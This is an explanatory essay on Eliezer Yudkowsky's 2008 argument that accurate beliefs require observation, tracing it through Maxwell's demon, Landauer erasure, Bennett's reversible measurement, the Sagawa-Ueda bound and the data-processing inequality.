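# Yudkowsky's thermodynamic argument that accurate beliefs require observation

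## What does the first post argue, and what physics does it use?

Yudkowsky claims that a mind can form accurate beliefs about a thing only by observing it, and he tries to derive this rule from the Second Law of Thermodynamics. The Second Law forbids a machine that runs forever on the warmth of its surroundings. If a mind could know the world without observing it, he argues, someone could use that mind to build such a machine.

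Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) introduces him as a senior researcher. He set out the argument in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, which he posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 27 February 2008, according to GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong. A shorter sequel that evening, *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, discusses people who talk themselves into believing without evidence. Both posts belong to a series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, which became the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in 2015, according to the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Mere Reality* lists them as essays 186 and 187, in the part headed "Lawful Truth".

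### Evidence as correlation

The argument treats a mind's beliefs as a map and the part of the world they are about as the territory. In *What Is Evidence?*, published in September 2007, Yudkowsky had asked how the map comes to match the territory, using an untied shoelace as his example. Sunlight bounces off the shoelace and enters the eye, the retina sends impulses to the brain, and the brain builds a model of an untied shoelace. He defines evidence as "an event entangled, by links of cause and effect", with the thing one wants to know about. By "entangled" he means that two things end up in correlated states because of the causes that connect them, not that they are entangled in the quantum sense.

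Evidence is causally entangled with the facts only if it differs when the facts differ, so contact alone is not enough. For example, a machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps at losing ones. A belief that rests on evidence must also change with the facts. A belief that someone would hold whatever they saw does not meet this requirement, which is how Yudkowsky explains the phrase "blind faith".

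Information theory puts a number on the correlation. Shannon entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and n equally likely states have log2(n) bits. That is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the actual state: three questions for a system X with 8 states, two for a system Y with 4. If X and Y have nothing to do with each other, finding the state of both takes five. But suppose, as Yudkowsky does in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, which he posted four days before the thermodynamics essay, that X and Y are always both odd or both even. Then learning that X is in state 5 leaves only states 1 and 3 for Y, and four questions settle everything. The question saved is the mutual information:

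I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit.

In these terms, an accurate map is a brain whose physical state shares bits with the territory. The 2008 post is about the physical requirements for two systems to come to share bits.

### Gears, ice cubes and phase space

Yudkowsky starts with a design for springs and gears that wind each other up forever. The US Patent Office will reject it without looking for the faulty wheel, because under the First Law of Thermodynamics energy cannot be created. Every interaction between particles conserves energy, so by induction any assembly of particles does too, however large. Adding gears therefore cannot produce a net gain, and an inventor who insists that the machine works has to say which wheel breaks the law. The same reasoning rules out the "reactionless drive", an engine that would push itself forward without pushing anything back, because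 every collision conserves momentum.

Energy conservation alone does not rule out every perpetual motion machine. A sealed box can turn ice cubes and stored electricity into warm water, and energy would also be conserved if the box turned warm water into ice cubes and electricity. Bennett (1987) describes a pneumatic drill whose compressed air comes from a one-way valve for molecules instead of a petrol compressor. The drill would not create energy, because it would cut concrete using heat from the air. The Second Law rules out both the drill and the reversed box, because the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, except by improbable fluctuation.

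To explain why, Yudkowsky uses phase space, the space of all possible states of a physical system. It has one dimension for each position coordinate and one for each momentum coordinate, so two particles need twelve. Each point specifies the state of the whole system. When someone drops a ball, the point representing the person and the ball together moves along a path.

Liouville's theorem, a result of classical mechanics, applies to any region of points, such as all the states compatible with what someone knows. As the laws of motion carry each point forward, the region can change shape but keeps its volume. Jaynes (1989), a physicist whom Yudkowsky quotes in the post, compares the region to water, which does not compress, so one can pump the water from a full tank into a larger tank but not into a smaller one.

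### The refrigerator

Yudkowsky's toy model replaces volumes with counts of states. X has 8 possible states and Y has 4, so the pair has 32, and the model's physics is a rule that sends each joint state to a later one. The left column below shows the rule he gives as a simplified example of a refrigerator, and the right column shows a rule that Liouville's theorem excludes.

| Refrigerator (allowed) | Merging states (forbidden) |
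|---|---|
| X1Y1 → X2Y1 | X2Y1 → X2Y1 |
| X1Y2 → X4Y1 | X2Y2 → X2Y1 |
| X1Y3 → X6Y1 | X2Y3 → X2Y1 |
| X1Y4 → X8Y1 | X2Y4 → X2Y1 |

In the refrigerator, Y is the part that gets cold. At the start, an observer knows that X is in state 1 but doesn't know which of its four states Y is in, so Y has 2 bits of entropy and X has none. At the end, Y is certainly in state 1, but X could be in state 2, 4, 6 or 8. The four possible starting states have become four possible end states, and the 2 bits of entropy have moved from Y to X.

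Under the forbidden rule, Y's entropy also drops from 2 bits to 0, but X does not change and entropy does not rise anywhere else to compensate. The rule merges four states into one. If physics allowed this, a machine could cool its contents without warming anything else.

So far entropy only moves around, but under the Second Law it grows. The growth comes from an observer not keeping track of exactly which states are possible. Remembering that X landed on an even number is a lot of trouble, and an observer who notes only that X is from 2 to 8 has seven possible states, which is log2(7), or about 2.8 bits. In a real gas the region of possible states keeps its volume but develops what Yudkowsky calls "squiggles and wiggles and convolutions", and any simple boundary around it takes in a lot of extra space. Reversing the process can't make entropy fall, because an observer who starts out knowing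 only that X is from 2 to 8 also has to allow for states 3, 5 and 7, and those have to end up somewhere too.

Yudkowsky calls the Second Law "inherently Bayesian", meaning that it governs what a reasoner should expect given the information they have. Some starting states of a glass of hot water would lead it to turn into ice and electricity, but someone who knows only the water's temperature must give that outcome a tiny probability.

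Jaynes worked out this physics decades earlier, in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965). An experimenter controls only a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure and volume, so the exact initial state varies from run to run within a region of phase space of volume W. For a process to work every time, that entire region has to fit inside the region that counts as the final result, so the final region cannot have a smaller volume than the initial one. Since entropy is S = k log W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, this means that entropy cannot decrease, which is the Second Law.

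A process can still violate the second law of thermodynamics by chance. According to O'Connor's *Jaynes on Entropy*, the probability of getting from condition A to a condition B of lower entropy is at most exp((S(B) − S(A))/k). For a heat engine with a cold sink at room temperature, the probability of delivering one microcalorie more than the law allows is at most about 1 in 10 to the power of 440 trillion.

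Jaynes also concluded in the 1989 paper that entropy depends on which quantities someone tracks. An experimenter who secretly manipulates a variable that a colleague has never thought to measure can produce, at will, what look to the colleague like violations of the Second Law.

### The demon that already knows

Yudkowsky imagines a glass of water about which all anyone knows is its temperature, 72 degrees. Then "Saint Laplace" reveals the exact position and velocity of every atom to someone. (The mathematician Laplace had imagined an intellect with that sort of knowledge.) The Shannon entropy of the water is now zero for that person. Yudkowsky says that, leaving quantum effects aside, this makes the water colder.

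Yudkowsky calls the water colder in the sense that a person who knew where every molecule was going could draw electricity out of it and leave an ice cube behind. A thermometer left in the glass would still read 72 degrees. *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* compares the water to a spinning flywheel, whose energy of motion is readily available for use. He writes that the energy of the molecules is "heat" because we don't know the water's exact state.

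Some physicists would put this differently. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) distinguish the Gibbs entropy, a property of a probability distribution, from the Boltzmann entropy, a property of an individual system. For a large system in thermal equilibrium, the two are practically the same. Away from equilibrium they can differ, and there Goldstein and colleagues hold that the Second Law is about the Boltzmann entropy. On their view, Saint Laplace does not change the entropy of the glass. But an informed person could do the same things with the water on either view, and the rest of Yudkowsky's derivation depends only on that.

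The person who exploits the knowledge is a Maxwell's demon. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined an agent at a gate between two halves of a gas who lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, until one side is hot and the other cold. According to Yudkowsky, nobody can refrigerate food this way because the demon generates entropy when it inspects the molecules and decides which to let through. A demon that already has the information does not need to inspect them.

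Call the demon M and the water Y, with four states each. Because the demon knows the water's state, only the matching pairs can occur at the start. M1Y1 stays as it is, M2Y2 goes to M2Y1, M3Y3 to M3Y1 and M4Y4 to M4Y1. In bits:

| | H(M) | H(Y) | I(M;Y) | Joint entropy H(M,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |
| After | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 |

The four starting states lead to four different end states, as Liouville's theorem requires. The demon has used up 2 bits of mutual information to reduce the water's entropy by 2 bits. Its memory still holds 2 bits, but they now record only the water's earlier state. The demon can't simply erase that record, because if M also ended in state 1 every time, four states would merge into one, as in the forbidden table.

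Yudkowsky uses this to answer the objection that knowledge is subjective and so can't matter to physics. Knowledge is in a brain, and when a brain represents the water accurately, its physical state correlates with the water's. A Szilard engine uses such a correlation to extract work, at most kT ln 2 for one bit of information about a molecule's position, where T is the absolute temperature.

### From demons to arguments

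If knowledge can make water cold, then knowledge gained without work would make it cold without work. Yudkowsky therefore states a converse, on which the post's argument depends, that one system cannot gain mutual information with another without (a) interacting with it and (b) doing thermodynamic work. Otherwise, he argues, one could build a Maxwell's demon that violates the Second Law, and with it Liouville's theorem.

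To fill in the step, suppose the demon and the water are each equally likely to be in any of four states, independently of each other. Together they have sixteen possible joint states, or 4 bits. For the demon to come to match the water, with each still spread evenly over its four states, the sixteen possibilities must shrink to four, or 2 bits, which can happen only if a third system takes up the difference. This count assumes that the demon's memory starts out random. Condition (b) is also open to dispute, because on a rival account entropy must rise elsewhere when old records are erased, not when new ones are acquired. Yudkowsky mentions this account in parentheses and dismisses the distinction as "just a matter of words and perspective".

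Yudkowsky also sets aside logical truths, because they do not help anyone cool water and a reversible computer can work them out using as little energy as one likes. The argument therefore describes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of what it knows. He says any lesser mind will be less efficient, but admits that he was still thinking through the formalism for this part.

Yudkowsky draws a lesson for ordinary belief: "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it." He tests this with a demon that operates the gate on blind faith, with firm beliefs about the molecules' velocities that didn't come from observing them. If blind faith produced accurate beliefs, this demon could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes. In the four-state model, there are sixteen combinations of the demon's belief and the water's state, but only four joint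 states in which the water is cold. A rule that keeps distinct states distinct can't send all sixteen to those four. The demon will still guess right a quarter of the time in this model, but it has no realistic chance with a glass of water.

A day later, in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky restated the point for minds in general. If a mind begins with no mutual information with some part of the world and later has 10 bits, it must have met evidence and handled at least some of it correctly. He compares this to a wheel that spins without being plugged in, which should make us look for a hidden battery. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan asked him what was so great about Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Yudkowsky again drew on thermodynamics,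 calling the theorem "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition".

The 2008 post ends by returning to the inventor's machine and comparing its gears to the steps of a long argument. If no step brings in information about the unseen, Yudkowsky sees no way for the whole argument to contain any. He asks anyone with such an argument to point to the specific step that violates the laws of physics by giving them true knowledge of what they have not seen. Until they can, he does not accept that making the argument bigger and cleverer will provide that knowledge.

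## Does gaining knowledge cost thermodynamic work?

Yudkowsky's condition (b) was that one system cannot gain mutual information with another without doing thermodynamic work. This holds for a demon that completes a whole cycle, in which it measures a system, uses what it learned, and clears its memory for the next round. But physicists worked out, over about fifty years, that a demon with a blank memory can in principle measure a system without doing work.

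### From Szilard to Bennett

Szilard (1929), in *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System*, imagined a cylinder that contains a single molecule and stays at a fixed temperature. A man slides a piston into the middle and notes whether the molecule is above or below it. If the molecule is above, he lets it push the piston slowly down, and the piston lifts a weight. Then he takes the piston out and starts again. If we ignore what happens inside the man, each round turns heat from the surroundings into work.

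Szilard then replaced the man with a lever. The molecule's position determines which way the lever tips, and the lever stays there after the molecule moves, so it acts as a memory. He argued that such a memory would break the Second Law unless measuring produced entropy. When the piston divides the cylinder in half, the average entropy required is k ln 2. As Earman and Norton (1998) point out, he got this figure by assuming that the demon obeys the Second Law, though he also calculated it for a simple inanimate device.

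In *The Negentropy Principle of Information*, Brillouin proposed as a general rule that every observation produces at least k ln 2 of entropy and that more accurate observations are less efficient. He attributed the entropy to the light a demon needs to see a molecule, since light carries energy. Yudkowsky's 2008 post takes the same position.

Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) models a one-bit memory as a particle that can sit in either of two wells, ZERO or ONE, with a barrier between them. Suppose a machine has to leave the particle in ONE wherever it started. If the particle is known to be in ZERO, the machine can push it over the barrier and recover the energy on the way down. If the particle is known to be in ONE already, the machine does nothing. But a single push that works in both cases requires friction. Without friction, the motion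 could be run backwards, and then a particle at rest in ONE would have to end up in two different places. Resetting a bit without looking at it therefore gives off heat, of the order of kT.

Landauer also doubted Brillouin's argument, because two systems can interact without dissipating anything. But he thought that useful computers could not avoid irreversible steps. He later wrote in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (Landauer, 1994) that most of the plausible early conjectures in this field had been wrong, and he included his own mistakes.

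Charles Bennett, also at IBM, proposed in 1982 that measurement can be done without thermodynamic work and that erasure preserves the Second Law. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains this with two program instructions. If register y is blank, y := y + x copies x into it, and y := y − x undoes the copy. Each instruction exactly reverses the other, so neither merges any states, and a slow enough mechanism can carry them out with arbitrarily little heat. One can rewrite any deterministic computation in steps of this kind if the machine keeps a copy of its input. This is why Yudkowsky could say that a reversible computer finds logical truths with arbitrarily little work.

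### One full cycle

The example of the four-state demon M and water Y shows when work is required. This time the demon starts with a blank memory (state 1) and does not know which of four states the water is in. Entropies are in bits.

| Step | Rule | H(M) | H(Y) | I(M;Y) | H(M,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | M1Yi | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Measure | M1Yi → MiYi | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use | MiYi → MiY1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
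| Reset | MiY1 → M1Y1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measurement maps four joint states to four distinct joint states, so it need not release heat. Using the record to cool the water also maps four states to four. Resetting the memory would merge four states into one, so two bits of entropy must go into the surroundings as at least 2kT ln 2 of heat, or about 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. A Szilard engine could have extracted at most 2kT ln 2 of work from the same record, so the demon cannot gain net work.

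Right after measuring, the demon could clear its memory without doing work by running the measurement backwards, because the water's state matches the record. Once the demon has cooled the water, the two no longer match, so it can't clear its memory this way.

So condition (b) is false as Yudkowsky states it. A demon with a million blank cells can fill them all with accurate observations and give off almost no heat. But blank memory is limited, and clearing those cells required moving their entropy somewhere else. A mind that gains information has to either do work or use up blank memory, so a mind with finite memory eventually has to do work if it keeps learning.

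### Is the choice "just a matter of words"?

Seven months after Yudkowsky dismissed the difference as one of "words and perspective", Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, derived a bound that partly supports him:

W(measure) + W(erase) ≥ kT × I

Here, I is the mutual information that the measurement yields, in nats (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats). Only the sum of the two costs has a minimum. Either cost can be zero or negative if the other makes up for it.

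Sagawa and Ueda show this with a memory that consists of a particle in a box with a partition. The particle is on the left for "0" and on the right for "1", and both outcomes are equally likely. If the two sides are the same size, measuring takes no work and erasing takes kT ln 2, as in Bennett's account. If the left side instead takes up four fifths of the box, erasing takes no net work. The demon first slides the partition to the middle, which yields about 0.22 kT of work on average. It then removes the partition and squeezes the particle back into the left four fifths, which takes the same amount. But measurement now takes work. Recording a "0" still takes none, but recording a "1" means forcing the particle into a space a quarter the size, which takes about 1.39 kT.

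| Memory | Measuring | Erasing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 0 | kT ln 2 | kT ln 2 |
| Sides of 4/5 and 1/5 | kT ln 2 | 0 | kT ln 2 |

Yudkowsky is therefore right that no demon can gain net work over a whole cycle, but wrong about how the required work is divided between measurement and erasure. That division depends on how the memory is built, so it is a physical fact and not a choice of words. The example also shows that Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 per erased bit holds only for a symmetric memory.

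Some physicists still argue on quantum grounds that measurement requires work. Zurek (2003), in *Maxwell's Demon, Szilard's Engine and Quantum Measurements*, analysed a quantum version of Szilard's engine and found that measurement requires at least kT ln 2 of work per bit. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, argues that a gas molecule has no definite position until the partition goes in. The partition halves the uncertainty in the molecule's position, which by Heisenberg's principle doubles the uncertainty in its momentum, and she calculates that this raises its entropy by k ln 2. Her result depends on counting only momentum towards thermodynamic entropy, which is usually calculated from phase space volume and so includes position too. Even if she is right, the demon needs the same amount of work as in Bennett's account, but at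 measurement instead of erasure.

### What experiments have measured

Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues carried out the "use" step in 2010. They put a microscopic plastic particle in an electric field that acted like a spiral staircase and used a camera to track its random jiggling. Whenever the particle jumped up, they changed the field to stop it from falling back, so it climbed without anyone pushing it. They converted about 28% of the information into free energy, the energy available for work. In 2014 Jonne Koski and colleagues built a Szilard engine in which a single electron replaced the molecule, and extracted close to kT ln 2 of heat per bit from the surroundings.

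Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the reset step in 2012. They used a laser to hold a silica bead about 2 micrometres across in a double well much like Landauer's, as *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes. They lowered the barrier, moved the bead to the chosen side and calculated the heat from its path. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests that used nanomagnets, feedback traps and a single atom.

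Quantum tests are harder to interpret. In one experiment with three quantum bits, researchers found the expected heat when averaging over many runs. But Koski and fellow physicist Jukka Pekola cautioned in Science News' *Information is physical, even in quantum systems, study suggests* that a single quantum bit had stood in for the usual large heat bath. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet and colleagues (2025) used a much larger system, a cloud of ultracold atoms that behaves like a quantum field. They abruptly changed the field's properties and tracked how entropy and information changed in different parts of it. The results agreed with the theory. The physicist Jens Eisert told TU Wien that Landauer's principle is already a theorem, and that he was excited by what the experiment revealed beyond it.

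### Norton's objections

The philosopher of physics John Norton doubts that information explains why Maxwell's demon fails. He and John Earman argue that if the demon is a physical system that obeys the Second Law, a principle about information adds nothing, and that if the demon doesn't obey the law, no such principle will restrain it. Bennett considers this one of the best objections to Landauer's principle and grants much of it. He replies that the principle still explains how the demon fails, and that it corrects the common belief that all measuring and copying requires thermodynamic work.

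Earman and Norton also described a demon that seems never to erase anything. Its one-bit memory starts at L. If the demon finds the molecule on the left, it runs program L, which extracts the work and leaves the memory at L. If it finds the molecule on the right, it sets the memory to R and runs program R, which extracts the work and then changes the bit, now known to be R, back to L. Each program is reversible, and the gas and the memory both end where they began. Bennett answered that both programs end by jumping to the same first instruction. Nothing in the machine then records which program has just run, so two states have become one, and the demon must do work at that step.

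Norton's more recent objection is that molecular noise jostles every tiny machine, so any step might run backwards. As Kastner quotes him, making completion more probable than reversal by some ratio requires an entropy increase of k times the natural logarithm of that ratio, whatever the machine is computing. For odds of 19 to 1, that is about 2.9k, over four times k ln 2. On this view, a measurement can happen without increasing entropy, as Bennett claims, only if it is no more likely to finish than to reverse. Bennett accepts that a machine with a very weak drive wanders back and forth and moves forward only slowly, but he treats this as a limit that one can approach.

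The bead experiments can't settle this, because they measure the heat the bead gives off but not the energy the laser and its controls use. If Norton is right, every real measurement takes work, as condition (b) requires. But that work is needed to make the machine reliable, and a machine that reliably made inaccurate records would need it too.

### Is known water really colder?

Readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim that water is colder when the states of its molecules are known. One asked whether a finger in the water would still get burned. Yudkowsky answered that someone who knew the state of every molecule could wait for a moment when all those near the finger were moving slowly, though the wait would usually be absurdly long.

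The reader has a point about the word "colder", since a thermometer would read the same as before. In Sagawa and Ueda's formulas, a demon with information I can extract up to kT × I of extra work from a system in contact with a heat bath at temperature T, but T doesn't change when the demon learns something. Yudkowsky could call the water hot but exploitable without changing his derivation, though the phrase would be less striking.

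Accounts of entropy differ on whether it belongs to the observer or to the system. Jaynes made it depend on which quantities someone tracks, while Goldstein and colleagues tie the Second Law to the Boltzmann entropy of the individual system. Entropy can also be defined without mentioning anyone's ignorance, as *algorithmic entropy*, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a state. A random string therefore has more of it than a patterned one, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) explains.

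### A backwards arrow of time

The statistician Cosma Shalizi turned the observer's view against itself. Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, starts from three assumptions:

- The laws of motion are reversible.
- The observer updates beliefs by Bayes's rule.
- Thermodynamic entropy is the observer's uncertainty about the exact state.

Reversible motion leaves an observer's uncertainty unchanged, and a new observation reduces it on average. Entropy therefore never rises on average, and usually falls. As Shalizi puts it, "watching a pot closely enough will keep it from boiling." Suppose an observer knows only that a system is in one of eight numbered states, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Checking whether the number is odd or even leaves 2 bits. The system then moves on, and the four remaining possibilities become four others. If two of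 those are odd and two are even, another check leaves 1 bit.

At least one of the assumptions must be dropped. Dropping reversible motion means changing basic physics. Jaynes in effect dropped Bayes's rule by choosing, at each moment, the most uncertain distribution that fits the current measurements and ignoring earlier ones. Shalizi finds this inconsistent, because Jaynes did use a system's history when he needed it to explain spin echoes, in which apparently disordered atomic spins line up again. Shalizi would rather drop the third assumption, and notes that a Bayesian about probability can do so.

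The paradox bears on Yudkowsky's account, in which entropy grows because observers don't bother to track every possible state. Shalizi considers a similar defence, that the observer lacks the computing power to use old data. He objects that entropy would then depend on the observer's processing speed, so an observer with a faster computer could make a gas's entropy fall just by watching it.

Part of the paradox goes away if the observer is a physical system, as Yudkowsky insists. In the table above, measuring removes the demon's uncertainty about the water, but the joint entropy of demon and water stays at 2 bits because the uncertainty is now in the demon's memory. Observation therefore doesn't violate the Second Law, but this doesn't explain why a kettle's entropy should depend on who is observing it. Shalizi's solution to that problem is the simplest. Yudkowsky can accept it because his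 derivation relies on correlations that a machine can exploit and a rule against merging states, neither of which requires entropy to be subjective.

### Does Liouville's theorem give the Second Law?

Yudkowsky calls the Second Law a corollary of Liouville's theorem, which is too strong, because the theorem works equally well in both directions of time and the Second Law does not. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if one reversed the velocity of every molecule in a gas, the gas would retrace its path and its entropy would fall, and classical mechanics allows this just as readily. Ernst Zermelo based his objection on Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which *Jaynes on Entropy* states as the claim that a closed system always eventually returns almost to its original configuration. A gas that started in the corner of a room and spread out would therefore one day gather there again.

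Physicists have to add something to get an entropy that rises. Boltzmann assumed that molecular collisions are effectively random. Kastner (2026), in *Maxwell's Demon*, argues that classical mechanics can't justify this assumption, because it is deterministic, and that the randomness must come from quantum theory. More commonly, physicists describe the system coarsely, as Yudkowsky does when he draws a simple boundary around a convoluted region. But *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) points out that the same method, applied backwards in time, predicts that entropy was also higher in the past. Avoiding that prediction requires the further assumption that the universe began in a special state of low entropy.

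None of this weakens the case against the demon, which doesn't need the full Second Law. It needs only the rule that phase space volume does not shrink, which also holds for Loschmidt's reversed gas. This rule requires more than keeping states distinct. A freezer that halved the velocity of every molecule would never merge two states, but it would halve the range of every momentum coordinate. With three such coordinates per molecule, the entropy would drop by 3 bits per molecule with no compensating increase elsewhere, and Liouville's theorem forbids that.

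### How large is the cost?

At 300 kelvin, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, kT ln 2, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. A millionth of a calorie is enough to erase about 180 terabytes. But Landauer noted in 1961 that any practical machine gives off many orders of magnitude more heat than this minimum, and Bennett says the same of nearly all data processing today.

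The work required also has little to do with whether a belief is true. Clearing a bit from a symmetric memory takes at least kT ln 2 of work if its two values were equally likely, whether it held a careful observation or a coin flip. A demon that forms beliefs without looking at the molecules could do this work as easily as one that looks, but its beliefs would still not match the molecules. Lack of energy therefore doesn't explain why no one can form accurate beliefs without evidence.

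## Does it follow that no one can know without observing?

If energy does not explain why accurate beliefs need evidence, probability might. Yudkowsky's second post, *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, republished on the website Read the Sequences, is about people who accept that something is improbable and believe it anyway, such as a lottery player who says nobody can prove his ticket won't win. Yudkowsky blames school, where pupils must repeat what the teacher tells them but can ignore what a classmate suggests. He argues that people learn to think they must accept what is certain but may ignore what is only probable.

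Yudkowsky answers with the example of a smashed egg. It is also only probable that the egg won't reassemble itself and leap back into your hand, but expecting it to do so doesn't help. He writes that probabilities may be states of belief, but the laws of probability are theorems. Anyone who gives the egg a tiny chance of recovering therefore has to expect it to stay broken. In the comments, one reader objected that the egg cannot recover, because smashing it turns energy into sound and heat. But that energy is still in the room, and the laws of motion allow it to return. Another reader asked for a less extreme case. Yudkowsky offered lottery tickets and then roulette, where he thinks the argument is just as good but easier for people to ignore.

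Yudkowsky also knew a man who was convinced he could build a reactionless drive out of wheels and gears. The man had an Excel spreadsheet to prove it, which he couldn't show anyone because he was still developing the system. A spreadsheet that correctly applies classical mechanics must show no net thrust. Adding gears only gave the man more chances to make a mistake and miss it. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to believe without evidence do the same with arguments, and "there's always some step where a tiny probability turns into a large one".

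Such an argument must contain an error, but the error may be spread over many small steps. Suppose someone weighs twenty considerations and overrates each by a factor of two. A critic looking for one large mistake will not find it, but together the small ones turn odds of a million to one against into roughly even odds.

### Reasoning can use evidence but not add to it

Condition (a) of the first post was that one system cannot gain mutual information with another without interacting with it. A short theorem of information theory, in which heat plays no part, gives the same result. Let W be the state of the world, D the data that reach a mind and B the belief it ends up with. If B depends on W only through D, then

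I(W;B) ≤ I(W;D).

This is the data-processing inequality. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on information theory, sums it up as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof splits the information that D and B together carry about W in two ways:

I(W;D,B) = I(W;D) + I(W;B|D) = I(W;B) + I(W;D|B).

The term I(W;B|D) is the information about the world that the belief adds once the data are known. It is zero because the belief depends on the world only through the data. The term I(W;D|B) cannot be negative, so I(W;D) is at least as large as I(W;B).

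Suppose a prize is behind one of eight doors, and a friend who has looked says only that the door's number is odd. This provides 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the door. Further thought cannot raise the chance of picking the right door above one in four. If the friend says nothing, I(W;D) is zero and so is I(W;B).

Yudkowsky's conclusion is right, but it doesn't need thermodynamics, because the theorem would hold even without the Second Law. If physics let states merge, a machine could cool water without increasing entropy elsewhere, but a demon sealed off from the water would still learn nothing about it, because nothing inside the demon would depend on what the water did.

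"Interacting" has to include indirect contact. One reader of the first post asked how he could know that the universe began in a state of low entropy, and another replied that he had heard it from people who relied on astronomers' data. Testimony of this kind can be very strong evidence. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark Xu puts the odds that a stranger has his name at a generous one to a million. After he introduces himself, the listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his name is Mark Xu. His introduction has shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits.

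A person can know a fact that did not cause their belief. Someone who finds a left glove in their pocket learns that the one at home is the right glove, though the two have had no contact since morning. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) that knowing a fact requires an appropriate causal connection between the fact and the belief, but he allowed for such cases. In one of his examples, a man says on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday. His listener can know that he will go, because the intention causes both the remark and the trip. Knowledge of the future depends on common causes of this kind.

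### How much evidence a lottery takes

Yudkowsky had worked out what the bound means in practice five months earlier, in Read the Sequences' *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*. In his example, a lottery draws six of seventy balls, which gives 131,115,985 combinations, or just under 27 bits of uncertainty. A player has a black box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. A beep therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, which is 2 bits of evidence that the combination wins. If several boxes err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply.

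| Boxes | Likelihood ratio if all beep | Losing combinations that pass, on average | Chance that a passing combination wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 131,115,984 | 1 in 131,115,985 |
| 1 | 4 | 32,778,996 | 1 in 32,778,997 |
| 2 | 16 | 8,194,749 | 1 in 8,194,750 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 125 | 1 in 126 |
| 14 | 268,435,456 | 0.49 | 67% |
| 17 | 17,179,869,184 | 0.008 | 99% |

The row for ten boxes shows how a person can go wrong with real evidence. A player who stops at the first combination that passes all ten tests might say, correctly, that the odds of a losing combination doing so are a million to one. But there are 131 million losing combinations, and about 125 of them will pass. (Yudkowsky's own figure is 131, because he rounds the ratio to an even million.) The player has confused the tiny chance that a losing combination passes with the large chance that a passing combination is a loser.

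Fourteen boxes bring the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour, and seventeen give 99% confidence. Those seventeen supply 34 bits of evidence, more than the draw's 27 bits of uncertainty. This is possible because bits of evidence measure how far an observation moves the odds on one hypothesis, which has no upper limit. The draw's entropy does limit mutual information, which measures how much information the belief and the draw share on average.

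Fano's inequality, which Xie also proves, sets a lower limit on how often someone will be wrong if they remain uncertain by a given number of bits. For a person to name the winning combination correctly 99% of the time, their beliefs would need at least 26.6 bits of mutual information with the draw.

### Lucky guesses

A belief can be true by luck. One reader of the first post pointed out that a fan who had felt sure the Giants would win on Sunday turned out to be right, so the fan's belief was accurate in the ordinary sense of the word. Another commenter replied that it is easy to have well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things believed with 70% confidence happen 70% of the time. People can do this just by being vague, but it is hard to be precise as well.

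The information bound supports the second commenter if the claim is about accuracy on average. Suppose someone scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On average, a forecaster can beat the base rates by at most I(W;D) bits per forecast, which is zero without data. A single guess can do much better, so Yudkowsky's rule should be about reliably accurate beliefs.

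In the second post, Yudkowsky imagines someone who hopes to put a hand safely into boiling water by guessing the water's exact state. He replies that this is even less likely than the water cooling the hand by chance, because the water would have to be in one of the many states that cool the hand, and the person would also have to guess which one.

Philosophers had their own reasons for not counting lucky true beliefs as knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be both justified and true without being knowledge. For instance, a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water may walk to the spot and find real water under a rock. Goldman responded to Gettier with a causal theory of knowledge, on which the traveller does not know that there is water there because the water under the rock played no part in producing the belief.

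### Instincts and priors

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. They do this without ever having seen the sea, so Yudkowsky's rule is false as a claim about individuals. But the instinct matches the beach because turtles that crawled inland left no descendants, so over many generations the beaches shaped the genes. Because the genes carry information about past beaches, the instinct fails when the world changes, and hatchlings now often crawl towards street lamps.

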